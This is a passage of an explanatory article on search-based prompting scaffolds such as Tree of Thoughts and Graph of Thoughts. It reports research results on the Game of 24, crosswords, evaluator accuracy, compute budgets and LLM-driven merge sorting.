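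With a breadth of 1, the program keeps a single state and never goes back, just like a chain, yet it still succeeds 45% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from listing several equations and comparing them before committing to one. About 60% of the chains had already failed after their first equation. A chain that begins with "4 + 9", for example, is left with 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24, so it can't succeed unless the model starts again.

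The second test used 20 small crosswords with five words across and five down. The program searched depth-first for up to 100 steps and backtracked whenever the model judged that a remaining clue had become impossible to fill. It got 60% of the words right and solved 4 of the 20 puzzles. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 got 15.6% of the words right and solved about 1% of the puzzles. When Yao and colleagues removed backtracking, the share of correct words fell to 20%.

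The gains in writing were smaller. The task was to write four paragraphs, each ending in a given random sentence. GPT-4 rated the tree's passages 7.56 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.93 for passages from a chain of thought that planned first. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of passages, some of the researchers preferred the tree's in 41 and the chain's in 21. But asking the model to revise a direct answer several times gave 7.67, slightly more than the tree.

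Tree search could add little on tasks that GPT-4 could already do. On 100 questions from GSM8K, a simple tree raised accuracy from 86% to 90%.

### Where the tree was lost, and why

Yao and colleagues also recorded the step at which each attempt at the Game of 24 failed. They counted an attempt as failed at the first step where every state kept in the tree was invalid or could no longer reach 24. For example, if the search had kept only the states in the fourth and fifth rows of the table above, the attempt would have failed at step one.

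A developer can learn a little more from the trace, because it contains the proposals as well as the labels. The evaluator failed if 13 − 9 = 4 was among the proposals and the program dropped it, and the generator failed if none of the proposals was a good equation. Code can work out which states are solvable in this game, so the developer can sort every failure this way.

Replacing the model in one role at a time gives similar information. With GPT-4 as both generator and evaluator, the tree search solved 74% of the games. With the weaker GPT-3.5 in both roles, it solved 19%. GPT-4 as generator with GPT-3.5 as evaluator reached 64%, but the reverse reached only 31%, so generating good equations was the harder part of this game.

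As with PaLM's answer of 40 for Henry's trip, none of this explains why the model proposed 4 + 9 = 13, or why it would label 10, 13, 13 "maybe". The text occasionally contains a good clue. When one crossword used the obsolete word "agend", GPT-4 judged it to be a misspelling of "agenda", so Yao and colleagues could reasonably conclude that the model didn't recognise the word. Arithmetic steps rarely come with such a clue.

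### Newer models on the same puzzles

The Game of 24 remained hard for a somewhat newer model using only a chain of thought. *MDToC* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released a year after the original experiment, solved 9% of the games with a chain of thought and 88% with Tree of Thoughts.

Reasoning models do better without a scaffold, since they can try an equation, reject it and go back within a single call. *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, 2025) tested three of them in June 2025 on 25 easier and 25 harder games, without letting them use code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76% of all the games and 65% of the harder ones, OpenAI's o3 solved 54% and 22%, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 47% and 32%. The most common mistake was to conclude that a game had no solution.

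These scores may understate what the models could do. Each prompt contained 25 games, and a model that had labeled one game unsolvable was more likely to label later ones the same way. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports 99.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, with a light scaffold that usually needed only one attempt per game. It used a different collection of games, so the results aren't directly comparable. The models in both tests are also well behind current ones, and the Game of 24 is probably no longer much use for evaluating current models.

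Planning puzzles show a similar change. In Blocksworld, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by legal moves. Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, found that GPT-5 solved every problem in their set directly, while GPT-4o solved 6 of 10. The small Qwen3-14B solved 23 of 50 with reasoning on. With tree search added, it solved 47 of 50 problems with short solutions, using an average of 330,000 tokens per problem.

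A model can also learn to write the search tree itself. *TSLM* (2026) trained a model on complete records of searches, and the model solved every Game of 24 puzzle in its test. On grid puzzles larger than those in the training data, the paper reports a score of 91.5%, compared with 42.7% for Tree of Thoughts.

### Branches that are nearly identical

A tree is only useful if its branches differ. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the branches were in a tree search on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They drew 20 continuations from each state and turned each one into a vector that represents its meaning. Most pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. States with more similar continuations also tended to produce fewer distinct final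 answers.

Raising the temperature, the obvious remedy, doesn't help much. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) uses action templates instead. The designer writes a list of actions, each a choice about how to continue. In an argument for banning single-use plastics, one action might be to give an example of an existing ban. A controller, which is a model call, picks a different action for each branch. The program then writes the opening words of the step, such as "For example", and the model has to continue from there.

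They tested this on 90 creative-writing prompts, with eight responses to each, and counted how many were meaningfully different. The actions here were personality traits and target age groups.

| Method (Qwen3-30B) | Different responses, temperature 0.5 | Different responses, temperature 1.0 | Quality score, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | 1.97 | 2.78 | 2.40 |
| Chain of thought with the actions in the prompt | 2.98 | 3.76 | 3.23 |
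| Action templates | 4.24 | 4.94 | 3.73 |

Action templates produced more variety at the lower temperature than ordinary branching did at the higher one. Choosing an action for each branch and forcing its opening words seems to matter, because Tree of Thoughts with the same actions in its prompt reached only 3.29 at temperature 1.0. Some of the variety should still come from the actions themselves, since they have the model write for different age groups.

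The trees in this test were only one step deep, so it measured branching rather than a long search. The method also requires writing the beginning of the model's response, which the commercial interfaces of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't allow. Creative writing has many good answers, and Bamberger and colleagues did not test whether templates find the one right step in a mathematics problem.

Huang and colleagues accept that some branches will be alike and spend less on them. For B candidates with vectors e₁, …, e_B, they compute

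U = the average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs i < j

If U is below a threshold, the program keeps fewer candidates and draws fewer continuations from each. The evaluator still selects which candidates to keep. With beam search, which is close to the breadth-first algorithm above, this reduced token use by about 10% to 42%. The largest reduction, about 90%, was for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with Monte Carlo tree search, which requires more computation and uses the results of earlier explorations to guide the search. Accuracy on GSM8K and on 500 competition problems changed by at most two points.

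Hamm and Ajanovic use the model to detect repetition. Before extending a state, the program shows the model the earlier states and asks whether the new one is novel, yes or no. Large savings seemed possible because a full tree for the Game of 24 has 3,698 states on average, and a classical planning rule based on novelty can discard 88.2% of them. In Blocksworld, with depth-first search and reasoning switched on, the check cut average token use from 330,000 to 18,000, but the number of solved problems fell from 47 to 42 out of 50. On a logistics puzzle, it cut token use from 69,000 to 9,000 without reducing the number of problems solved. On hard mathematics problems, it saved no tokens. In separate tests, the model reliably recognised exact repeats but almost always failed when a state was new but uninformative, so the method mostly removes duplicates.

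### Branches pruned too soon

Pruning can also delete the branch that would have led to the solution. When Yao and colleagues switched it off in the crossword test, the search reached the correct solution to four puzzles, three of which the normal version had failed to solve within 100 steps. But the overall share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%, because the program spent its steps on hopeless boards.

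Madahar (2025), in *Lateral Tree-of-Thoughts Surpasses ToT by Incorporating Logically-Consistent, Low-Utility Candidates*, describes the problem with a small formula. Let μ be the true worth of a branch, Δ the number of steps before it pays off and ε random error. The evaluator's early score is then

v = μ − λΔ + ε

where λ is a positive number that reflects the evaluator's preference for quick results. A sound branch with a distant payoff gets a low score and disappears.

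Madahar's remedy keeps two groups of states. A few high-scoring states form the main lines. States that score low but contain no logical error form a second pool, the laterals, and compete for further steps. Suppose there are 64 laterals. The program gives each one a single step, keeps the 16 that improved most and gives each of them 4 steps, then keeps the best 4 and gives each of them 16 steps. Each round takes 64 steps, so the three rounds take 192, whereas giving all 64 laterals 16 steps would take 1,024. As soon as a lateral scores as well as the main lines, it joins them.

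This method has no measured gains. Madahar labels the paper's results as forecasts, to be replaced once the experiments have run, so the title's claim that the method surpasses Tree of Thoughts is still a prediction. *Dynamic Parallel Tree Search for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) also provides some evidence against keeping weak branches. In the searches it examines, low-confidence states were the first to reach the best solution only 6.2% of the time, so a program that follows such states has to use very little compute on them.

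Azarmehr and colleagues tested a program that never deletes a state. At each step, it picks one of the states seen so far, with probability proportional to exp(−d), where d is the model's estimate of how far the state is from a solution. It picks promising states most often but can still return to a state with a poor score. With GPT-4, the program solved 81% of the same 100 Games of 24 and used about 15,300 tokens per game, including prompts. They report 74% and 19,200 tokens for Tree of Thoughts. The 81% counts a game as solved if either of two runs succeeded, and a difference of seven games could be chance.

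The program solved 15% of the 20 crosswords in 20 rounds, compared with 5% for a Tree of Thoughts search cut off after 20 steps. The original search, with up to 100 steps, solved 20%.

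## Judging partial solutions and paying for search

All of these searches rely on an evaluator to judge unfinished work and decide which states to keep. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* distinguishes this from the goal test, which checks whether a complete sequence of thoughts solves the problem. In the Game of 24, ordinary code can run the goal test, but deciding whether 4, 10 and 22 are worth more model calls is harder because it depends on steps the model hasn't written yet.

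### What a score should measure

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, define the value of a state s as

v(s) = r(s) + max v([s, a]), over all possible next steps a

Here r(s) is 1 for a correct finished solution and 0 for anything else, so v(s) is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds. An evaluator can't try every continuation, so it estimates the probability that v(s) = 1.

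The easiest evaluator to set up is the model itself, as in Tree of Thoughts. It needs no extra training, but it tends to approve its own work. In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 mark finished answers as right or wrong. On GSM8K it correctly marked 99.2% of the right answers but only 15.6% of the wrong ones. Its overall accuracy was 93.7%, while an evaluator that approved everything would have scored about 93%. GPT-4 caught 46.1% of the wrong answers on a set of competition problems, and 2.9% on questions that combine several facts.

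A trained scorer is a separate model that learns to grade solutions. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares two types. An outcome-supervised value model estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in the right answer. A process reward model predicts whether each step is correct. Their scores can differ. For example, a process reward model could score "4 + 9 = 13" highly because the arithmetic is correct, while a good value model should give it a low score because it is a dead end.

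Ordinary code can run a program against tests or check whether a number meets a known condition. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tree search works best on tasks with a reliable check of this kind. However, such checks usually apply only to finished solutions. A half-written program, for example, may not run.

### How one rejection ends a search

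Take the numbers 1, 5, 5 and 5. The only solution is 5 × (5 − 1 ÷ 5) = 24, so the first equation has to be 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. Suppose the model proposes four equations, the evaluator scores them from 0 to 1, and the program keeps the best three:

| First equation | Numbers left | Score | Kept? | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 = 25 | 1, 5, 25 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| 5 − 1 = 4 | 4, 5, 5 | 0.6 | yes | no |
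| 1 + 5 = 6 | 5, 5, 6 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 | 0.2, 5, 5 | 0.2 | no | yes |

The scores are plausible, since 25 is close to 24 and fractions look unpromising. But the search will now fail even if the evaluator is perfect from here on and the model proposes every possible equation. Independent chains don't have this problem. If one chain in 20 starts with 1 ÷ 5, about five in 100 will.

The risk of discarding the right state also grows with the number of judgments, and a program that judges only finished solutions takes that risk just once. If an evaluator keeps the right state 90% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it has a 41% chance of discarding that state within five steps (1 − 0.9⁵).

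Yu and colleagues measured how often this happens with two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. They had the model complete each partial solution several times and counted the partial solution as good if any completion was right. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by a value model, the search had generated a good partial solution and then dropped it.

Yu and colleagues also compared guided search with plain repeated sampling. When each method produced one solution, search did better, in one case by more than 20 points. When each produced 32, sampling did better on competition problems, by about 20 points over search guided by the value model and nearly 30 over search guided by the process model. Search also used more computation, because it generated eight candidates per surviving path at every step. However, they counted a problem as solved if any of the 32 solutions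 was right, so sampling's advantage is useful only to someone who can pick out the right one.

Early scores are also the least reliable. Cinquin and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model with its process scorer, and found that the correlation between score and final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Across 23 sets of mathematics problems, picking the best of eight complete solutions gave 72.7% accuracy, while the best beam search gave 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search gave 71.2%. The differences weren't statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more tokens.

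### The accuracy at which search begins to pay

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, varied the evaluator's accuracy directly. The model CodeLlama-13B wrote either database queries in the language SQL or short Python programs for GSM8K problems. The researchers then compared three ways to use an evaluator:

- Re-ranking samples several complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
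- Iterative correction has the model revise its best program for up to ten rounds, guided by the scores.
- Tree search builds a program one clause or line at a time. It has the model finish each partial program, scores the finished versions, and gives the new step the highest of those scores.

The first experiment used a simulated evaluator with access to the right answer. It returned a truthful score s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise. Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction up to τ = 0.8, then improved sharply at 0.9 and began to beat them. Iterative correction usually performed much like re-ranking unless the evaluator was perfect.

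They then tested real models as evaluators, first by showing them pairs of one correct and one wrong program and counting how often the correct one scored higher. On SQL queries from a collection called Spider, GPT-4 Turbo managed 76.5% and CodeLlama-13B 58.2%. When the researchers looked at 50 of CodeLlama's mistakes on a harder collection, they found that in half of them it had preferred a query that didn't run at all. An obvious fix is to run each query, give a score of zero to any that fail and show the evaluator the results of the rest. That helped a great deal, though not in the way an advocate of tree search would hope:

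| Evaluator (Spider) | Accuracy on pairs | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 57.5% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 58.3% | 52.7% | 56.2% |
| CodeLlama-13B, with execution | 83.6% | 65.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, with execution | 88.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with execution | 90.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
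| Simulated, always right | 100% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

Without any evaluator, a single greedy answer was right 62.3% of the time, so the weaker evaluators reduced accuracy. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods. It had the highest score on GSM8K, 51% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on a sample of 100 problems this was not a significant improvement over re-ranking.

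The 90% threshold is a rough guide. Simulated accuracy and accuracy on pairs are different quantities, which may be why GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 90% on pairs without benefiting from the tree. GPT-4 Turbo scored 93.8% on the GSM8K pairs but was too expensive to use in the full searches. Newer models are probably better judges, but we can't tell from this experiment how much they would gain.

Tree search sometimes failed even with a perfect evaluator. On the harder SQL collection, it got 25 queries wrong that iterative correction got right, and in 12 of these it had picked the wrong step among several with equal scores. The evaluator checks only whether a finished program is correct, so every step scores zero until the search finds a correct program, and the scores can't guide the search before then.

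### Better proposals or better judgments

If the evaluator is the bottleneck, a larger model in that role should help. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds*, tested this by changing the generator and the evaluator separately. Their results for the Game of 24, with Llama 3 models and a small Gemma model, were:

| Generator | 2B evaluator | 8B evaluator | 70B evaluator | Chain of thought, no tree |
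|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.18% | 1.29% | 1.85% | 1.57% |
| 70B | 10.76% | 33.38% | 33.76% | 10.44% |

With an evaluator of 8 billion parameters (8B), the larger generator raised success from 1.29% to 33.38%. With a 70B generator, replacing the 8B evaluator with a 70B one added less than half a percentage point. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the 70B generator scored 52.0% with either evaluator. Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that the generator matters more than the evaluator, and recommend pairing a large generator with a small evaluator.

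However, the 2B evaluator removed nearly all the benefit of the tree. With simulated evaluators, success rose with evaluator accuracy for every generator. Evaluator accuracy therefore matters in both studies, but going from 8 to 70 billion parameters improved it very little.

Following the recommendation saves money. Wang, Jain and colleagues solved 76% of the 100 harder Games of 24 for $159.87 with GPT-4 as both generator and evaluator. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, they solved 72% for $33.53. When GPT-3.5 generated and GPT-4 evaluated, the success rate fell to 38%, much as in Yao and colleagues' earlier test. The success rate also dropped steeply when the evaluator pruned at random.

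### The same budget for every method

A method that makes 200 calls should beat a method that makes one, so a fair test gives both the same budget. Wang, Jain and colleagues compared seven strategies this way on 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, counting both input and output tokens. Most tests allowed about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. The strategies included self-consistency, least-to-most prompting, plan-and-solve prompting and Tree of Thoughts. They also included multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and answer one another, and Reflexion, in which a model criticises its answer and tries again.

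Self-consistency usually matched or beat the other methods on five sets of mathematics, commonsense and multi-step questions. The main exception was a version of plan-and-solve with voting added, which did better on the multi-step questions. Debate did relatively worse after its first round, once the copies of the model had read one another's answers and begun giving less varied ones.

Tree of Thoughts was tested only on the Game of 24, where it outperformed the other methods by a wide margin with GPT-4, even at an equal budget. With GPT-3.5, it did worse than voting. The result fits what Chen, Wang and colleagues found about generators. However, this game suits Tree of Thoughts, since voting had barely helped GPT-4 in the original test.

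Using more computation to evaluate solutions can also be inefficient. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) tested a trained evaluator that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and had it check each solution 32 times. With Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, this method needed eight times as much computation as self-consistency to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat the best self-consistency score by 3.8%.

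Tree searches also differ in how they use a token budget. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per problem. DPTS, a parallel tree search, needs many trial runs before its value estimates become useful. With 3,000 tokens, the 8B model using DPTS produced no answer for 74% of 500 competition problems. With 10,000 tokens, that fell to about 31%.

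The other method, SSDP, merges similar states. It turns each new state into a vector, and if the vectors of two siblings have a cosine similarity above 0.75, it keeps one sibling and permanently discards the other's unexplored continuations. This finds a first answer quickly, and at 3,000 tokens the 8B model with SSDP produced an answer for 67% of the same problems.

But each merge shrinks the frontier, the list of states the program can still extend. When the frontier is empty, the search stops, even if tokens remain. SSDP used about 2,000 tokens per problem whether the limit was 3,000 or 10,000. With the 3B model on GSM8K, it ran out of states on 1,308 of 1,319 problems and got about 24% right. Mahila and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's vectors lie closer together, so the same threshold merges states that differ in substance. They propose adjusting the threshold to the remaining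 budget, but haven't tested this. They compared only the two tree methods, so their results don't show whether either would beat a simple vote.

Extra tokens can fail to help for other reasons. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) describes a tree search whose accuracy on GSM8K did not improve with a larger budget. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) avoids unnecessary branching by first using the model to check whether a step needs alternatives, and continuing with a single chain if it doesn't. Adding this check to three existing tree searches cut tokens, model calls and running time by 75% to 85% on GSM8K and a set of competition problems, often with little or no loss of accuracy.

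### Judging a step by where it leads

Most of the evaluators above score a state as it stands, but an evaluator can also simulate a few further steps and judge the result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using questions that a model answers by following links in a database of facts. The database always contained a path to the answer, so failures came from choosing the wrong links.

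Greedy selection takes the link with the best immediate score, and beam search keeps several of the best. Lookahead simulates following further links before choosing one. FLARE, the paper's own method, simulates three steps ahead by default, has a model compare the simulated paths, and uses the results to re-score the first step. It then takes only that step and plans again. In the table, a "trap" is a first link that scores well immediately but leads to a poor region of the database. Accuracy is measured on the hardest of three question sets and averaged over two Llama and two GPT-4o models in two agent programs.

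| Method | Accuracy | Chose a trap first | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 59.8% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

Wang, Wu and colleagues found that all the methods performed equally well when forced to begin with a correct link, and all failed when forced to begin with a trap. The first choice therefore seems to explain most of the difference between the methods.

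They also prove that widening the beam can't fix this in general. For any beam width B, one can construct a problem with B + 1 first actions where only the action with the lowest immediate score leads to a reward. The beam keeps the other B actions and drops that one at the first step. In some problems where every step-by-step score fails, simulating one step ahead is enough to find the best path. But lookahead can fail in a similar way, by missing a reward that arrives after the simulation ends.

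This is a worst-case result, and beam search may do much better on ordinary problems. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a theoretical advantage for beam search over methods that judge only complete answers. The two results presumably depend on different assumptions about how misleading the scores can be.

Lookahead takes more computation per decision, but Wang, Wu and colleagues report that FLARE was more accurate than the alternatives at similar total token counts. Its advantage depends on simulating a step correctly with little computation. Following a link in a database meets that condition, but a language model may make mistakes when it predicts the next three lines of a proof.

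### When the model backtracks on its own

Since reasoning models already backtrack within a call, an external tree may only repeat their work. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared backtracking inside a chain with independent attempts, given equal computation. They trained very small models, with 17 and 38 million parameters, on Sudoku and on CountDown, a version of the Game of 24 with a variable target. Some models learned from records of depth-first searches, including the dead ends. Others learned only from correct solutions and made many separate attempts, which code checked for a correct one.

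Independent attempts worked better on CountDown, while backtracking worked better on Sudoku. In CountDown, the backtracking model had copied the inefficient search in its training data. When Qin and colleagues shortened those records by leaving out a step, the model roughly matched independent attempts. Reinforcement learning then improved the backtracking models at every budget, but had mixed effects on the models trained to make independent attempts. Developers of reasoning models also use reinforcement learning, so this result favours backtracking within a single call, although the models tested were too small to show whether the same is true of large ones.

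In tests on larger models, several separate attempts mostly work better than one very long one. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Prompting them to keep thinking could lower accuracy, while dividing the same number of tokens among parallel chains maintained or raised it. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar gap with Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 models and attributed it mainly to a lack of exploration when a model produces its attempts in sequence.

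Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, divided a budget of 24,000 reasoning tokens in four ways. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 30 in the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions:

| Use of the budget | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | R1-distilled Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 20, 18 | 18, 16 | 12, 10 |
| Three calls and a vote | 19, 18 | 20, 16 | 11, 14 |
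| Answer, criticism and revision | 18, 20 | 21, 14 | 9, 10 |
| Three calls and a fourth to combine them | 24, 22 | 21, 16 | 12, 10 |

Combining three attempts solved 105 of the 180 problems, compared with 94 for a single call, and most of the gain came from Qwen3-8B. Each competition had only 30 problems, so a difference of two or three could easily be due to chance. The single call may also have been at a disadvantage, because Iacobacci and colleagues inserted the word "Wait" whenever a model stopped before using its full budget.

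None of these alternatives prunes partial solutions. Beam search does, and *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested it on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B fell sharply with more than two beams. For Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed flat or declined, even though wider beams used more computation. But the program ranked the beams by the probability the model assigned to their text, without a separate evaluator. A fluent but wrong step can be very probable, so the result is stronger evidence against this kind of ranking than against search with a good evaluator.

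Some evidence also favours external search. In Hamm and Ajanovic's Blocksworld test, tree search helped Qwen3-14B even with reasoning switched on, although it had a far larger budget than a single call. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent completes tasks through a series of actions, FLARE raised a prompted agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without external search.

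## Merging partial results in a graph

A tree search can choose between branches, but it can't combine them. If one branch has sorted the first half of a list and another has sorted the second half, no state in the tree contains both sorted halves. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction by allowing a thought to have several parents.

Besta and colleagues (2024) classify scaffolds by how their thoughts connect. In a chain, each thought has at most one parent and one child. A tree allows several children, and a graph also allows several parents, which they call aggregation. They compare aggregation to dynamic programming, which solves subproblems and then combines the solutions.

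### Vertices, edges and transformations

Formally, Graph of Thoughts is a tuple (G, 𝒯, ℰ, ℛ):

- G = (V, E) is the reasoning graph. V contains one vertex per thought, and E contains directed edges. An edge from t₁ to t₂ means that the prompt for t₂ included t₁ and told the model to use it.
- 𝒯 is the set of transformations that can change the graph.
- ℰ is the evaluator, which scores a thought. It can take the whole graph into account, because a score may depend on the other thoughts.
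- ℛ is the ranking function, which returns the h best thoughts, usually those with the highest scores.

A transformation adds vertices V⁺ and edges E⁺, and can also delete some, V⁻ and E⁻:

V′ = (V ∪ V⁺) \ V⁻  
E′ = (E ∪ E⁺) \ E⁻

The three main transformations differ in what they add:

| Transformation | New vertices | New edges |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | v₁, …, vₖ | from v to each new vertex |
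| Refinement | none | from v to itself |
| Aggregation | one, v⁺ | from each of v₁, …, vₖ to v⁺ |

Generation produces branches, as in a tree. In refinement, the model rewrites a thought, and a loop in the graph shows that the new version keeps the old one's connections. Aggregation merges several thoughts into one, which a tree can't express.

The program keeps two graphs. The graph of operations is a plan that the user writes in advance, such as "split, sort, merge", and it stays fixed during the run. The graph reasoning state is a record of the thoughts produced so far and their scores, and it grows with every call. Sorting two different lists of the same length uses the same plan but produces different records.

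### Sorting 32 digits

Their main example is sorting a list of digits from 0 to 9, with repeats. GPT-3.5 could do this for short lists but tended to lose count of repeated digits in longer ones. For 32 digits, the plan has four steps:

1. Split the list into two halves of 16.
2. Sort each half five times and keep the best attempt.
3. Merge the two sorted halves ten times and keep the best attempt.
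4. Repair the merged list ten times and keep the best attempt.

That makes 1 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 31 model calls. Ordinary code picks the best attempts using an error score, X + Y. X is the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order. Y is the difference between each digit's count in the input and in the output, summed over all digits.

Suppose the input is 3, 1, 2, 2 and the model returns 1, 2, 3. The order is right, so X = 0. The digit 2 appears once instead of twice, so Y = 1 and the score is 1. The output 1, 3, 2, 2 also scores 1, because it has the right digits but one pair, 3 and 2, in the wrong order. Only a correctly sorted list scores 0.

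In a complete run included in the paper, the model split the list correctly, but only one of its five attempts to sort the first half was right. The other four were identical and were missing a 1. The same happened with the second half, where four identical lists were missing a 6. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong list both times, while the error score identified the right one.

All ten merges were wrong, though the best was missing only one digit, a 1. Nine of the ten repairs were also wrong, including one with ten errors. The other repair was correct, but its explanation wrongly listed eleven missing digits when only one was missing. The program kept this repair because it scored only the list.

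### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues compare structures by latency, the number of hops from the start to a final thought, and volume, the number of earlier thoughts with a path to that final thought. Suppose every structure has N thoughts and each thought takes the same time to produce.

In a chain, the last thought comes after all the others, so latency and volume are both about N. If the program divides the N thoughts among k separate chains, each chain has a latency and volume of about N/k.

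In a tree where every thought has k children, level d contains kᵈ thoughts. The lowest level holds a large share of all N thoughts, so its depth is about logₖ N. Only one path leads to each leaf, so a leaf's volume is also about logₖ N.

The graph is a tree of this kind with its mirror image attached at the leaves, so that the branches merge again until one thought is left. The path to the last thought is about twice as long as the path to a leaf, so its length is still proportional to logₖ N. But every other thought has a path to the last one, so the volume is about N.

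| Structure | Latency | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | N | N |
| k separate chains | N/k | N/k |
| Tree | logₖ N | logₖ N |
| Graph (tree plus mirror image) | logₖ N | N |

With k = 2 and eight thoughts in the middle, the graph has levels of 1, 2, 4, 8, 4, 2 and 1 thoughts, 22 in total. The last thought is six hops from the start, and 21 thoughts lead to it. A chain would need 21 hops to have as many thoughts leading to its last one. A leaf in a two-way tree of 31 thoughts is four hops from the start, but only four thoughts lead to it.

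Low latency saves time only if the program sends independent calls at the same time. Fricke, Malberg and Groh (2026), in *Framework of Thoughts*, built a system that does this. It cut the time a graph scaffold took to sort 128 digits from 259 seconds to 30. Parallel calls and the reuse of stored answers made scaffolds 10.7 times faster on average across their tests.

Volume counts all the thoughts that could have influenced a result, whether or not they did. An edge records what the program put into a prompt, but the model may not have used all of it, and finding out what it used takes a separate test. Fricke and colleagues allow for this by defining an edge as showing which thought "may have influenced which other thought". A high volume therefore means that a result could draw on more information, but it doesn't guarantee a better answer.

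### Results with GPT-3.5

Besta and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 100 inputs per task and compared the graph with two versions of Tree of Thoughts. One generated many candidates per round. The other, which used fewer candidates over more rounds, was much cheaper but usually somewhat less accurate.

With 128 digits, the graph's median error was about 62% lower than the more expensive tree's, and the graph cost over 31% less. Its median error was also lower than the cheaper tree's, by about 69% at 128 digits and 61% at 64, but the gain at 32 was negligible. The graph also beat a chain of thought by about 65% at 64 digits, but it cost much more.

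Fricke and colleagues repeated the comparison on lists of 128 digits with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tree averaged 18.4 mistakes per list and cost 15.9 cents, while the graph averaged 12.7 mistakes and cost 5.0 cents. The graph's 31% reduction in mistakes was smaller than in the original medians, but its cost saving was larger. They then tuned settings such as the number of attempts per step, without letting the cost rise. The tree improved to 18.2 mistakes and the graph to 12.1, so the graph's lead probably isn't due to a lucky choice of settings.

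### How much of the gain is merge sort?

Splitting a list, sorting the parts and merging them is merge sort, a textbook algorithm. A person chose it and wrote it into the plan, so the model never had to work out that splitting the list would help. The merge prompt also explains the procedure: compare the first elements of the two lists, move the smaller one to the result, and repeat. The position paper *Position* (2026), on how graphs can help language models, also notes that Graph of Thoughts depends on careful manual design.

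In Fricke and colleagues' comparison, each call in the tree had to sort or repair the whole list of 128 digits, while the graph began with eight lists of 16. The comparison therefore changes two things at once, because a person has split the graph's task and the program can merge the results. Measuring the benefit of merging alone would require giving both methods the same short lists.

It is also odd to use a language model for the merging. Code can merge two sorted lists without error, but GPT-3.5 failed ten times out of ten in the published run. A script that used the model only to sort the short lists and merged them in code would probably make fewer mistakes and fewer model calls.

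The evaluator gives the method just as much help. To compute Y, the code has to count how often each digit occurs in the input, and printing each digit that many times would already sort the list. Besta and colleagues also tested set intersection, where the task is to find the numbers that two sets share. The evaluator scores each attempt by comparing it with the true intersection, so the program needs the answer to pick the best attempt. Fricke and colleagues' tree also used an error count, so this scoring gives both methods an advantage over a single call but doesn't explain the graph's lead over the tree. Most real problems have no such score.

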